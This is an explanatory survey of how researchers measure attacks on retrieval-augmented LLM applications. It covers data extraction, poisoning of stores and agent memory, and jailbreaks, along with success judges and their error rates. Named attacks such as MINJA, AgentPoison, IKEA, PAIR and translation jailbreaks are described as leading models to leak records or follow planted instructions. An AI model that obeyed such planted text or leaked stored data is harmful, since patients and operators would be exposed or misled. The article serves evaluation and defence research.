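# Evaluation metrics for attacks on retrieval-augmented LLM applications

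## What is attacked in a retrieval-augmented application, and what can be measured?

A retrieval-augmented application searches a store of texts and adds what it finds to the prompt, the text a large language model responds to. Developers use this design, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because a model's training data is fixed and soon out of date, while a store can hold this morning's price list or a hospital's own files. Unlike a chatbot without retrieval, the application has a store from which attackers can steal valuable data, and its retrieval step can pass text written by outsiders to the model. Researchers mostly measure attacks on these applications by how often they succeed, how many queries they need, and how often they get past a safety filter.

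A clinic's assistant might have 1,000 patient records in its retrieval memory (the store it searches), one per patient, and be able to message patients and staff. A receptionist might ask it to find the patients who are due a blood test and message them. An attacker might want to obtain the records, make the assistant give a doctor a false dosage, or make it send a patient's file to an outside address.

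### From query to answer

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two steps that happen before anyone asks a question: chunking, which cuts long documents into smaller pieces, and embedding, which turns each piece into a list of numbers (a vector) so that a computer can compare pieces by meaning. When a query arrives, the application runs four more steps.

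1. It embeds the query, turning it into a vector as well.
2. It compares that vector with the vectors in the store and retrieves the k most similar texts.
3. It assembles a prompt out of its own instructions, the retrieved texts and the query.
4. It passes the prompt to the model, which produces an answer or, if the application has tools, an action such as sending a message.

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, put this into two formulas. Write q for the query, D for a store of N texts D₁ to D_N, E for the encoder that makes the vectors, and σ for a similarity score such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Retrieval is then

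R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }, for i = 1 to N,

and the answer is y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where F is the model and P the instruction prompt.

As the formulas show, an attack can fail in at least two places, retrieval and generation. A planted text affects an answer only if it ranks among the top k for a query that somebody actually asks, and a patient's record leaks only if the application retrieves it and the model then reproduces it. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, criticize earlier work for not separating the two stages, since an attack can retrieve widely without getting the model to copy anything. The choice of k matters too. It ranged from 2 to 20 in the earlier studies they compare, so a single query to the clinic's assistant could bring two patients' records into the prompt or twenty,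 depending on k.

So far the store has been a fixed document collection, which the operators fill and the application only searches. Many agents (applications in which a model works through a task in repeated steps, often with tools) also write their own memory. Tran and colleagues add an update rule U for this case. At each step t, the model produces a memory artifact mₜ alongside its action, and U adds it to the memory: Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, mₜ). If the clinic's assistant saves a note after every conversation and searches its notes later, anyone who can talk to it has some influence over what it stores.

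*MIND* (2026), a paper on defending agent memory, describes two well-known attacks. AgentPoison assumes limited write access to the store, whereas the MINJA attacker only sends ordinary queries, worded so that the agent itself saves the attacker's records to memory. A MINJA-type attack therefore has an extra stage that can fail, the write to memory, and if the write succeeds, the effect may show up only in a later session. With a fixed collection, the attacker plants the text from outside, so an evaluation needs to measure whether anyone's query retrieves the text, but not whether the application stored it.

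### Who controls what

**Extraction** attacks try to get stored texts out through the application's answers. The attacker controls little besides the query. In the threat model of *MARAGE* (2025), an extraction attack, the attacker can write any query but cannot change how the application builds its prompt, and starts with no knowledge of what the store contains. Qi and colleagues model the attack as a sequence of T queries, each of which has to steer the retriever toward the wanted texts and get the LLM to repeat them. The target may be one patient's record or as many of the 1,000 records as possible. The first goal is measured by whether the record was extracted, and the second by how much of the store was.

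**Hijacking** attacks try to change what the application answers or does. The attacker usually controls a planted text, while an innocent user writes the query. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) assume that attackers can insert arbitrary text, for instance by editing a Wikipedia page that the operators use to build the store, but cannot alter anyone's query. Some of the attacks they test try to produce a chosen false answer to a particular question. Others try to make the application refuse to answer either particular questions or any question that contains a trigger phrase. Attacks on an agent can also try to cause an action, such as sending a message from the clinic to the wrong person.

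A few attackers control both the query and a planted text. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists one attack that pairs poisoned passages with a suffix on the query. The MINJA attacker turns queries into planted texts. Planting is by far the more studied route. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 42 begin with malicious content in the store and 16 with attempts to infer or extract private knowledge.

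**Automatic generation of adversarial prompts** is a method that can be used for both extraction and hijacking. The attacker runs a program, often with a second language model inside it, that writes a prompt, observes the response and writes a better prompt. The program may write extraction queries, texts to plant, or new wordings of a forbidden request, meaning one that the application should refuse. (An attack that gets a model to comply with such a request is a jailbreak.) What the attacker controls depends on where the program's output goes. DGEA, one of the extraction attacks that Qi and colleagues test, chooses each new query to lie far from the texts it has already obtained, to reach new parts of the store.

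*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes an attack in a situation close to the clinic's. The target was EHRAgent, an agent for electronic health records, with 200 entries in its memory. Thirty prompts from a prompt generator recovered 50 of the 200 stored private queries.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with black-box access to a component sees only its inputs and outputs. An attacker with white-box access knows the component's internals, above all its parameters, the numbers set during training. Tran and colleagues call the cases in between grey-box, for example when the attacker also sees the probability the model assigns to each word fragment it produces.

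A single label such as "black-box" rarely describes a whole attack, because the store, the retriever and the model can each be open or closed to the attacker. The *MARAGE* attacker has black-box access to the application but, in one scenario, also has the weights of its language model. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) treats knowledge of the data as a separate dimension from access to the model. For attacks that plant texts, the most valuable knowledge may be which question the user will ask. Ten of the thirteen attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark require the attacker to know this in advance, and only the three triggered attacks do not.

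Papers also define "black-box" and "white-box" differently, so two "black-box" success rates can come from attackers with quite different powers. Tran and colleagues let a black-box attacker query the retriever and see the ranked results, while Zhang and colleagues allow no queries to the retriever. A white-box attacker can modify the model in Tran and colleagues' definition, but can only read the retriever's parameters in Zhang and colleagues'.

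When Qi and colleagues gave the attacker a different embedding model from the application's, DGEA's extraction at the retrieval stage fell sharply. Two other attacks, IKEA and CopyBreak, which use a language model to write natural-sounding queries, did about as well with either embedding model.

### Three metrics

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases judged successful under a stated success rule and budget. A test case is a single goal for the attack, such as producing one false answer or sending one message. The judge may be a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. The budget limits the resources the attack may use on each case.

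Query efficiency relates what an attack achieves to the number of target calls it needs, where a target call is one response drawn from the target. Two attackers who each recover 50 of the clinic's records score the same on ASR-like measures of how much was recovered, but if one needed 30 target calls and the other 3,000, the second attack is far easier for the clinic to notice and far more expensive to run. *Spore* (2026) includes query efficiency in its definition of an extraction attack, in which the attacker tries to minimise the number of queries needed to narrow a piece of personal information down to a short list of candidates. The length of the list is capped separately, by the number of guesses the attacker can try before a lockout.

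The bypass rate is the share of attacks that a safety filter fails to stop. A safety filter is any component that blocks or removes suspicious queries, retrieved texts or outputs. If the clinic's filter blocks 60 of 100 attack queries, the bypass rate is 40 percent. An attack that gets past the filter can still fail. If 10 of the remaining 40 queries extract a record, the success rate per query is 10 percent.

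### The same name for different counts

ASR is ambiguous because "test case" can mean many different things. Qi and colleagues treat each query as a test case, and count it as a success if a language model judges the answer informative and the retriever has returned at least one of the target texts. This measure does not account for repeats. An attacker who extracted the same patient's record from the clinic's assistant a hundred times could score 100 percent by query while recovering only 0.1 percent of the records. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), which studies extraction from agents' long-term memory, instead measures the share of all stored records that the attacker extracts.

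Attacks that plant texts have their own units of measurement. Zhang and colleagues count targeted questions and check whether the application gave the attacker's answer to each. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also reports an "attack success rate", but it counts a success when a malicious instruction is written into the agent's memory. It reports a separate rate for how often the instruction then changes the agent's behaviour, computed only over the successful writes. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) makes a similar division and counts the last stage in conversation sessions. For jailbreaks, the unit is typically the forbidden request. In *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found researchers deciding by hand which responses to count.

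In the clinic, these units come out as follows.

| Unit | One unit at the clinic | What counts as a success | Source of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One message from the attacker to the assistant | An informative answer, with a target record retrieved | Qi and colleagues |
| Record | One of the 1,000 patient records | The attacker recovers it | *Isolated but Exposed* |
| Question | One question that a doctor will ask | The assistant gives the attacker's answer | Zhang and colleagues |
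| Memory write | One attempt to plant a standing instruction | The instruction is in memory afterwards | *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* |
| Session | One later conversation in which the planted memory comes up | The assistant's behaviour reflects it | *Hidden in Memory* |
| Forbidden request | One request that the assistant ought to refuse | A person judges that the response complies | Ni and colleagues, on jailbreak studies |

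Even when the unit is fixed, the success rate depends on which cases are included in the denominator. *InjecMEM* (2026), an attack on agent memory, reports one success rate among the cases where the agent retrieved the planted record and another for retrieval and success together. Suppose the clinic's assistant receives 100 relevant queries, retrieves a planted note for 40 of them, and obeys the note in 36. The attack succeeds in 90 percent of the cases where the assistant retrieved the note, but in 36 percent of all relevant queries, and a paper could report either figure as "ASR".

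### Is there a standard yet?

In early 2025, Ni and colleagues wrote that the RAG literature "lacks standardized datasets and unified evaluation frameworks", and they found no established datasets or baselines for privacy. Gan and colleagues, writing about the evaluation of RAG systems in general, called a unified approach an "ongoing research frontier".

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, published in May 2025, tests 13 planting attacks and seven defences on a common set of question-answering datasets. Qi and colleagues' 2026 benchmark does the same for six extraction attacks and four defences, so readers can now compare how much two extraction attacks recover from the same store under equal conditions.

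Results are still hard to compare across kinds of attack, and across papers that set their own conditions. Xu and colleagues surveyed work up to April 2026, including Zhang and colleagues' benchmark and one for knowledge extraction, and found no shared test harness that covers every point of attack. They judged headline success rates from different studies "not directly rankable". Leakage results had the same problem, since one study reports how well an attacker can tell whether a record is in the store and another reports how many texts were extracted word for word. They propose a written protocol but provide no software to run it. Of the five robustness benchmarks that Tran and colleagues tabulated in August 2026, four report an attack success rate and none covers extraction.

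*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) presents an attack that plants forged reasoning in an agent's memory. The paper counts an attack as successful only when the agent acts safely with a clean memory and takes the attacker's action with the poisoned one. It does not compare its attack success rate (ASR) with those of MINJA and AgentPoison, because the attacks differ in their targets, their assumptions about the attacker and how success is measured.

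## What counts as a successful attack, and who decides?

The same reply can count as a success or a failure, depending on the judge. Suppose an attacker plants a note in the clinic's store that lists a drug's dose as 50 mg when the correct dose is 5 mg. A doctor asks about the drug, and the assistant replies that one note lists 50 mg but the patient's chart lists 5 mg. A judge that searches the reply for "50 mg" records a success, while a person would probably record a failure. Most of the research on judges concerns jailbreaks, but studies of retrieval-augmented applications use the same kinds of judging rules.

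### Success rules in use

The simplest rule for planted texts counts an attack as successful if the attacker's target answer appears as a substring of the reply. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule and adds a list of paraphrases for each target answer, so that "fifty milligrams" would count as well as "50 mg". The list reduces missed successes, but the rule still wrongly counts replies that mention the false answer in order to reject it, or that contain it by accident, as "150 mg" contains "50 mg".

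**Absence of refusal phrases.** Many jailbreak studies check for refusals because a forbidden request usually has no single target answer. Under the rule that *GuidedBench* (2025) calls NegativeKeyword, an attack succeeds unless the reply contains a phrase from a list of refusal phrases. Under PositiveKeyword, an attack succeeds if the reply contains any phrase from a different list. Neither rule tests whether the reply answers the request. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43 percent success rate against GPT-4 for a jailbreak that translates questions into Scots Gaelic. The replies they got were generally vacuous or incoherent, but NegativeKeyword counts an incoherent reply as a success if it contains no refusal phrase.

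**Trained classifier.** Some studies judge success with a moderation classifier, a model trained to detect harmful or toxic text. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that a reply can contain toxic language without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can be neutrally worded. If the clinic's assistant hands over a patient's file in polite clinical language, the reply contains no toxic language for a toxicity classifier to detect. HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, has a classifier built to judge attacks. It takes a description of the forbidden behaviour and the reply, and predicts whether the reply is an instance of that behaviour.

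A general-purpose language model can judge an attack by reading the request and the reply and following a written rubric. JailbreakBench asks for one overall verdict. JailbreakRadar requires the reply to add something beyond the prompt, to give some of the requested information or at least show willingness to, and to stay relevant. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. A willing but useless reply could pass under JailbreakRadar and fail under JADES, so the rubric partly determines what counts as success.

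**Human label.** Researchers usually treat human judgment as the reference, but people disagree too. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on multi-turn jailbreaks, annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on whether a conversation contained a violation (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 replies. Their reliability score was 0.88 on the final verdict, but only 0.54 on whether a reply treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help. A single reviewer labelled the rest of the 859 replies. Human labels can also miss factual errors, since a reply may seem specific and convincing to someone who cannot check it.

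Mu compared six automated judges against human labels, using the same language model for the five that need one. On JailbreakQR, a set of 400 labelled replies, JADES agreed with the human labels in 92.3 percent of cases, StrongREJECT in 89.5 percent and HarmBench in 88.3 percent. JADES and JailbreakQR have the same developers, so this lead could reflect shared assumptions. However, JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, which a rival judge's developers built and which is harder because it contains no refusals.

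A judge can agree with human labels on most replies and still be poor at identifying successful attacks. People labelled 73 of the 330 replies in JailMeter-Eva as successes, so a judge that called every reply a failure would be right 78 percent of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5 percent of the time, but its precision was 64.7 percent, meaning that about a third of the successes it reported were false. Its scores together imply that it found about 55 of the 73 real successes and added about 30 false ones. It would have reported a success rate of about 26 percent, which is close to the 22 percent that people found only because the missed successes offset many of the false ones.

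### The StrongREJECT score

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure how useful a reply is to the attacker. A language model reads the forbidden request and the reply, writes out its reasoning and gives three ratings. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

*Refused* is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not, so a refusal makes the whole score 0. Under the instructions, a reply with no content relevant to the request also counts as a refusal, even if it is polite and willing. *Specific* and *convincing* are ratings from 1 to 5, which the evaluator rescales to 0–1 and averages. A reply that is not a refusal therefore scores (s + c − 2) / 8, where s and c are the raw ratings. For example, a reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625.

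The formula requires both willingness and ability because jailbreaks can reduce a model's ability. Souly and colleagues found that prompts that get past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers worse.

The rescaling is easy to overlook. *GuidedBench* prints the same formula with ratings from 0 to 5 and no rescaling step, which would let scores reach 5. If someone used raw ratings from 1 to 5 and counted any score above 0.5 as a success, every reply that was not a refusal would score at least 1 and pass, so the rubric would only check for refusals.

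StrongREJECT gives each reply a graded score, so reporting a success rate requires choosing a threshold. The success rate can then differ from the average score. Suppose a reply must score above 0.5 to count as a success. If half of the replies score 1 and half score 0, the average score and the success rate are both 0.5. If every reply scores exactly 0.5, the average is still 0.5 but the success rate is 0.

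To test the StrongREJECT evaluator, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 replies, obtained from four models with 17 jailbreak methods, and treated the median rating as the correct score. On a scale from 0 to 1, matching refusal strings overstated success by 0.484 on average, compared with 0.012 for the StrongREJECT rubric and 0.013 for the HarmBench classifier. OpenAI's moderation classifier understated it by 0.161. The correlation between string matching's ranking of the jailbreak methods and the human ranking was −0.394, so choosing the best jailbreak by counting missing refusals would have been worse than choosing at random. For the StrongREJECT rubric, the correlation was 0.846.

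### Eight attacks under three judges

Changing the judge can move an attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreak attacks against three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 forbidden requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. They also sent the requests unaltered. One judge looked for refusal phrases. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of replies, which counted risk scores above 0.5 as successes. A third was the model Qwen3-30B, which followed the StrongREJECT rubric and also used a threshold of 0.5.

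The table gives the percentage of requests judged successful, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages (translation) | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR (automatic refinement of prompts) | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting (repeated rephrasing) | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
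| GCG (optimised suffix) | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| ICA (example dialogues) | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

The low-resource-language attack translates a request into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu, and translates the reply back into English. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases by the refusal-phrase rule and in 4 of 150 by the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna replies and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, because the model treated translation as the task. The refusal-phrase rule counts such replies as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they give the attacker nothing.

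Neither the classifier nor the rubric is consistently stricter. The classifier gave the translation attack a far higher success rate than the rubric did, but it counted no successes for DeepInception, where the rubric counted 56 in 150. The refusal-phrase rule isn't always the most lenient either. On Vicuna it passed 40 percent of the ICA cases while the rubric passed 44 percent, so at least two replies contained a listed refusal phrase and still satisfied the rubric.

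In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without using any attack. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. Under the refusal-phrase rule, every request succeeded at least once, so the success rate was 100 percent. It was 80 percent under the classifier, 50 percent under the rubric, and about 42 percent in an informal manual check. With only one reply per request, the rate had been 0 under all three judges. Repeating the requests therefore seems to have produced some real successes, but half or more of those counted by the refusal-phrase rule were probably incoherent or unrelated text.

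Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also changed a ranking. On Vicuna, rewriting beat DeepInception by 64 percent to 32 under the rubric. When each attack had at most five candidate replies per request, DeepInception won by 66 percent to 16.

The study has no human labels for the replies, so nobody can calculate how often each judge was wrong. Two judges may disagree because they define success differently, even if neither made a mistake. Souly and colleagues' validation doesn't establish the error rate of the rubric judge here, which used a different model. When an attack produced several replies, the refusal-phrase rule accepted any reply without a listed phrase, a separate scorer picked the one reply that the classifier would see, and the rubric judge took its own highest score. Qwen3-30B, the rubric judge, also steered PAIR and wrote the prompts for PAP, the attack that ranks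 first under its scores. Nguyen and colleagues ran the complete experiment only once and don't claim statistical significance.

None of this is likely to explain the 93-percentage-point gap on the translation attack, especially since manual reading showed what had gone wrong. The ranking of the attacks in the middle of the rubric column is much less certain.

### How judge errors change a success rate

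Evaluators can use human labels to work out the effect of a judge's errors. Two rates describe these errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as successes.

Take 1,000 test cases in which the attack really succeeds 100 times, and a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. The judge finds 90 of the 100 real successes. It also wrongly counts 10 percent of the 900 failures, which adds another 90. It reports 180 successes, or 18 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent, and half of the successes it reports are false. In general,

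observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, this is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The direction of the error depends on the attack's true success rate. The same judge would report 82 percent for an attack that actually succeeds 90 percent of the time. The judge therefore overrates weak attacks and underrates strong ones. This shrinks the difference between two attacks by a factor of TPR − FPR, here from 80 points to 64. A poor judge inflates the scores of weak attacks the most, because nearly all of their cases are failures that it can mistake for successes.

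*ATTCK-R* reports measured error rates for its judge. On 300 labelled conversations, the judge had an FPR of about 0.12 and missed about 15 percent of real violations, for a TPR of 0.85. The choice of judge mattered, as three candidate models scored 86, 66 and 62 percent on F1, which combines precision with the share of violations found. From the error rates, the paper estimates an error margin of about ±0.025 on the attack success rate. By the formula above, the error is larger than that for most success rates. An attack with a true rate of 10 percent would be measured at 19.3 percent, and one with a true rate of 90 percent at 77.7 percent. The error stays within 0.025 only if the true rate is between about 35 and 54 percent.

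The examples so far assume that the judge's error rates are the same for every attack. When they differ, the judge can also reverse a ranking, as Nguyen and colleagues note. Suppose the true success rates are 30 percent for attack A and 20 percent for attack B. A's successes are subtle, so the judge finds only 70 percent of them, and it counts 5 percent of A's failures as successes. The judge finds 90 percent of B's successes, but B's failures are long, confident nonsense, and it counts 20 percent of them as successes. The observed success rates are then 24.5 percent for A and 34 percent for B. Correcting them requires separate judge error rates for each attack.

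### False successes over many attempts

Many attacks may try repeatedly, and a test case counts as a success if any one of K replies passes the judge. Each extra reply is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If every reply is really a failure and the judge wrongly passes each with probability f, it correctly rejects one reply with probability 1 − f and all K with probability (1 − f)^K, provided that its errors are independent. The probability of at least one false success is therefore

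1 − (1 − f)^K.

If a judge wrongly marks 2 percent of failed replies as successes (f = 0.02) and there are 50 replies per test case (K = 50), an attack that never works would appear to succeed on 64 percent of test cases. With f = 0.01 and the same K, Nguyen and colleagues calculate 39.5 percent.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a judge often makes the same mistake on similar replies, and replies to one request tend to be similar. In the extreme case, where the judge is wrong about either all 50 replies to a request or none of them, the figure stays at 2 percent. The true figure usually lies between 2 percent and the formula's result, so the formula is better used as a warning than as a correction. To measure the effect, people have to label the replies that the judge selected as successes after all the attempts, because a random sample of single replies will not reveal it.

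Attacks that generate prompts automatically make the problem worse when the judge that scores the attack also guides the search. In *ATTCK-R*, the judge gives the attacker feedback during the attack and then decides whether it succeeded. The *InceptionRAG* search rewards candidate texts when the target answer appears in the reply, which is essentially the rule that later scores the attack. Such a search can exploit the judge's errors as easily as the target's. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a separate judge for the final score where possible.

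### Why a rate needs a no-attack baseline

Even with a perfect judge, the success rate doesn't show how many of the successes the attack caused. Models sometimes comply with undisguised forbidden requests, and applications sometimes give wrong answers from a document store that hasn't been poisoned. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna satisfied the rubric on 24 percent of the unaltered requests. Averaged over the three models, the success rate under the rubric was 8.0 percent with no attack and 2.7 percent with the translation attack, so by that measure translating the requests was less effective than leaving them unaltered.

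The MLCommons benchmark builds the comparison into its design. It takes 264 forbidden requests, 24 from each of 11 categories of harm, and sends each to a model twice or more, once as it stands and again after an attack has transformed it. The same judge scores both versions. Maple and colleagues call the difference between the safe-response rates in the two conditions the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack.

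The increase in unsafe responses due to an attack is the unsafe rate under attack minus the unsafe rate without it. Across eight open-weight models and 11 attacks, the unsafe rate rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent. Attributing the full 18.65 percent to the attacks would make their effect look more than twice as large as it was.

The baseline matters most when categories differ. The attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies about violent crimes from 1.56 to 16.67 percent, an increase of 15.11 points, but lowered the rate for sexual content from 20.31 to 17.67 percent, a decrease of 2.64 points. The rates under attack alone would suggest that the attacks worked about equally well on both. Three of the eight models also had lower unsafe rates overall under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons, among them that the model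 failed to interpret the transformed request, that the judge failed to interpret a disguised reply, or that the model detected the attack and therefore refused. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Subtraction also removes part of the judge's error. If TPR and FPR are the same in both conditions, applying the earlier formula twice and subtracting gives

observed gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap.

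Subtracting the success rate without the attack from the rate with it cancels the false positives that inflate both, although the measured gap is still smaller than the true one. But if attacked replies are harder for the judge to assess, as Maple and colleagues say they are, the errors don't cancel fully.

A fair baseline gives the unaltered request as many tries as the attack gets. Nguyen and colleagues raised the success rate on Llama 2, as judged by the rubric, from 0 to 50 percent just by repeating the unaltered request 100 times. Comparing an attack that gets 100 tries with a single plain request would therefore credit the attack with the effect of repetition.

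For planted texts, the baseline is the result of asking the same question with a clean store. If the attacker wants the clinic's assistant to give one particular false dose, the baseline is usually close to zero, because the assistant is unlikely to give that figure otherwise. It can be much higher if the attacker wants a "no" to a yes-or-no question, or any wrong answer at all. Subtracting totals can also hide changes that offset each other. Suppose the assistant gets 10 of 100 questions wrong with the clean store and 15 with the poisoned one. The poison may have caused five new errors, or it may have caused eight and removed three. Recording the result for each question in both conditions shows which happened. The success rule in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* already includes this case-by-case comparison.

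### Do validated judges work on retrieval-based attacks?

The correction for judge error works only if the error rates were measured on replies like those in the study. On labelled replies, the MLCommons benchmark's judge missed 16.4 percent of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9 percent of replies even if all of them were safe, but the observed rate under attack was only 18.65 percent. The correction therefore gives a true rate of (0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379), or about −42 percent, which is impossible. The judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of the safe replies in the benchmark itself, plausibly because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Maple and colleagues say that their absolute rates are not precise estimates.

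*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels for replies from different combinations of model and attack. It found that judges that score well in validation on ordinary harmful content can become unreliable when the attack or the target model changes, because attacks may distort the text and models word their replies differently. A judge validated on jailbroken chatbots may therefore do worse on a retrieval-augmented application, whose replies quote and combine retrieved texts.

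Few papers seem to validate success measures on attacks against retrieval. *InceptionRAG* does so by comparing the substring rule with three language model judges and with people on three question-answering datasets.

| Dataset | Substring rule (%) | Language model judges (%) | Human judgment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 92 | 93, 92 and 87 | 87 |
| HotpotQA | 86 | 89, 89 and 89 | 88 |
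| MS-MARCO | 80 | 81, 80 and 80 | 80 |

The totals are close, and the paper concludes that the substring rule is reliable enough for its experiments. On Natural Questions, though, the rule's success rate was five points higher than the human one, so at least 5 of every 92 successes it counted were false by human judgment. On HotpotQA its rate was two points lower, so it must have missed some successes. The totals on MS-MARCO were equal, but the rule and the people may still have disagreed about individual replies, because missed and false successes cancel out, as most of them did for JailbreakBench's judge. Calculating TPR and FPR requires paired labels for each reply, and the comparison reports only the totals.

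The test conditions also suited the substring rule. The experimenters told the application to end with a short final answer and capped its output at 100 tokens (word fragments), which left little room to mention a false answer and then reject it. The clinic's assistant might compare a planted note with a patient's chart over several paragraphs, which would create many more chances for the rule to be wrong.

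## How is the extraction of stored data measured?

An extraction attack usually takes many queries, and each reply may contain several stored records, repeat a record the attacker already has, or contain nothing from the store. Evaluators can count records, retrieved texts or queries, and this choice can change the same attack's score from 12 percent to 85 percent.

Suppose an attacker sends the clinic's assistant 200 queries and wants any of its 1,000 patient records. The assistant retrieves four records for each query, or 800 in total. Many are repeats, so only 300 different records reach the model. The model reproduces 120 of them, and 170 of its 200 replies are informative.

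### Records, slots and queries

Coverage is the share of distinct records in the store that the attacker has recovered. Here it is 120 / 1,000, or 12 percent. Coverage is the first metric to check for a patient who wonders whether the attacker has their record.

The benchmark by Qi and colleagues divides by slots instead. Write Rᵗ for the set of records retrieved for query t, |Rᵗ| for the size of that set, Aᵗ for the reply, T for the number of queries and D* for the set of records the attacker wants. Extraction effectiveness at the retrieval stage is

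EE_R = |(R¹ ∪ … ∪ Rᵀ) ∩ D*| / (|R¹| + … + |Rᵀ|).

A record that comes back several times counts once in the numerator and every time in the denominator. At the clinic, EE_R is 300 / 800, or 37.5 percent.

The generation-stage version uses a similarity score ψ, which compares each reply with the records retrieved for it:

EE_G = (ψ(A¹, R¹) + … + ψ(Aᵀ, Rᵀ)) / (|R¹| + … + |Rᵀ|).

EE_G counts a repeated record each time it appears. If ψ is 1 for a copied record and 0 otherwise, and the model copies the records in 320 of the 800 slots, EE_G is 40 percent.

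Combined effectiveness keeps only the records that the model reproduced. Let Rᵗ* be the records retrieved for query t whose similarity to the reply exceeds a threshold θ. Then

EE = |(R¹* ∪ … ∪ Rᵀ*) ∩ D*| / (|R¹| + … + |Rᵀ|),

which is 120 / 800, or 15 percent.

Combined effectiveness and coverage have the same numerator, so either can be calculated from the other using the number of slots and the size of the store. With 800 slots and 1,000 stored records, a combined effectiveness of 15 percent corresponds to a coverage of 15 percent × 800 / 1,000 = 12 percent. The two metrics behave differently over the course of an attack. A single query that leaks four records has a combined effectiveness of 100 percent and a coverage of 0.4 percent. If the attacker extracts the entire store with 400 queries, coverage is 100 percent, but combined effectiveness can't exceed 1,000 / 1,600, or 62.5 percent.

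The benchmark's ASR is the share of queries that both retrieve a target record and get an informative reply. Here it is 170 / 200, or 85 percent. The reply doesn't have to contain anything from that record, and the language model that judges whether it is informative is given only the reply. If a question about blood pressure happens to retrieve a patient's file and the assistant answers from general knowledge, the query counts as a success even though nothing leaked.

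ASR and EE_G don't penalize repeats, so an attack that gets the model to copy the same four records 200 times scores 100 percent on both, but 0.5 percent on EE_R and 0.4 percent on coverage.

### Copied and paraphrased records

The values of EE_G and EE depend on what ψ measures. Qi and colleagues use two versions of ψ, a lexical one that measures shared wording and a semantic one that compares embeddings.

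ROUGE-L recall, a common lexical measure, is the share of a record's words that appear in the reply in the same order. Suppose the record is "Patient takes 5 mg of warfarin daily for atrial fibrillation," and the assistant replies, "She has an irregular heartbeat and is on a small dose of a blood thinner." Only one of the record's ten words, "of", appears in the reply, so the score is 10 percent, although the reply reveals the patient's condition and the type of drug. A reply that copies the record but changes the dose to 50 mg would score 90 percent.

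The choice between semantic and lexical similarity matters most for IKEA. *Silent Leaks* introduced this attack, which extracts knowledge through benign-looking queries and so avoids the malicious instructions that detectors look for. IKEA never asks for a copy, so the application mostly paraphrases the stored text. In one run on medical conversations, IKEA's generation-stage score was 55.9 percent by semantic similarity and 10.9 percent by lexical similarity. Its lexical score was 0.23 percent on a Chinese medical dataset and 1.98 percent on a Vietnamese one, while an attack that demanded verbatim copies scored 60.7 and 100 percent respectively.

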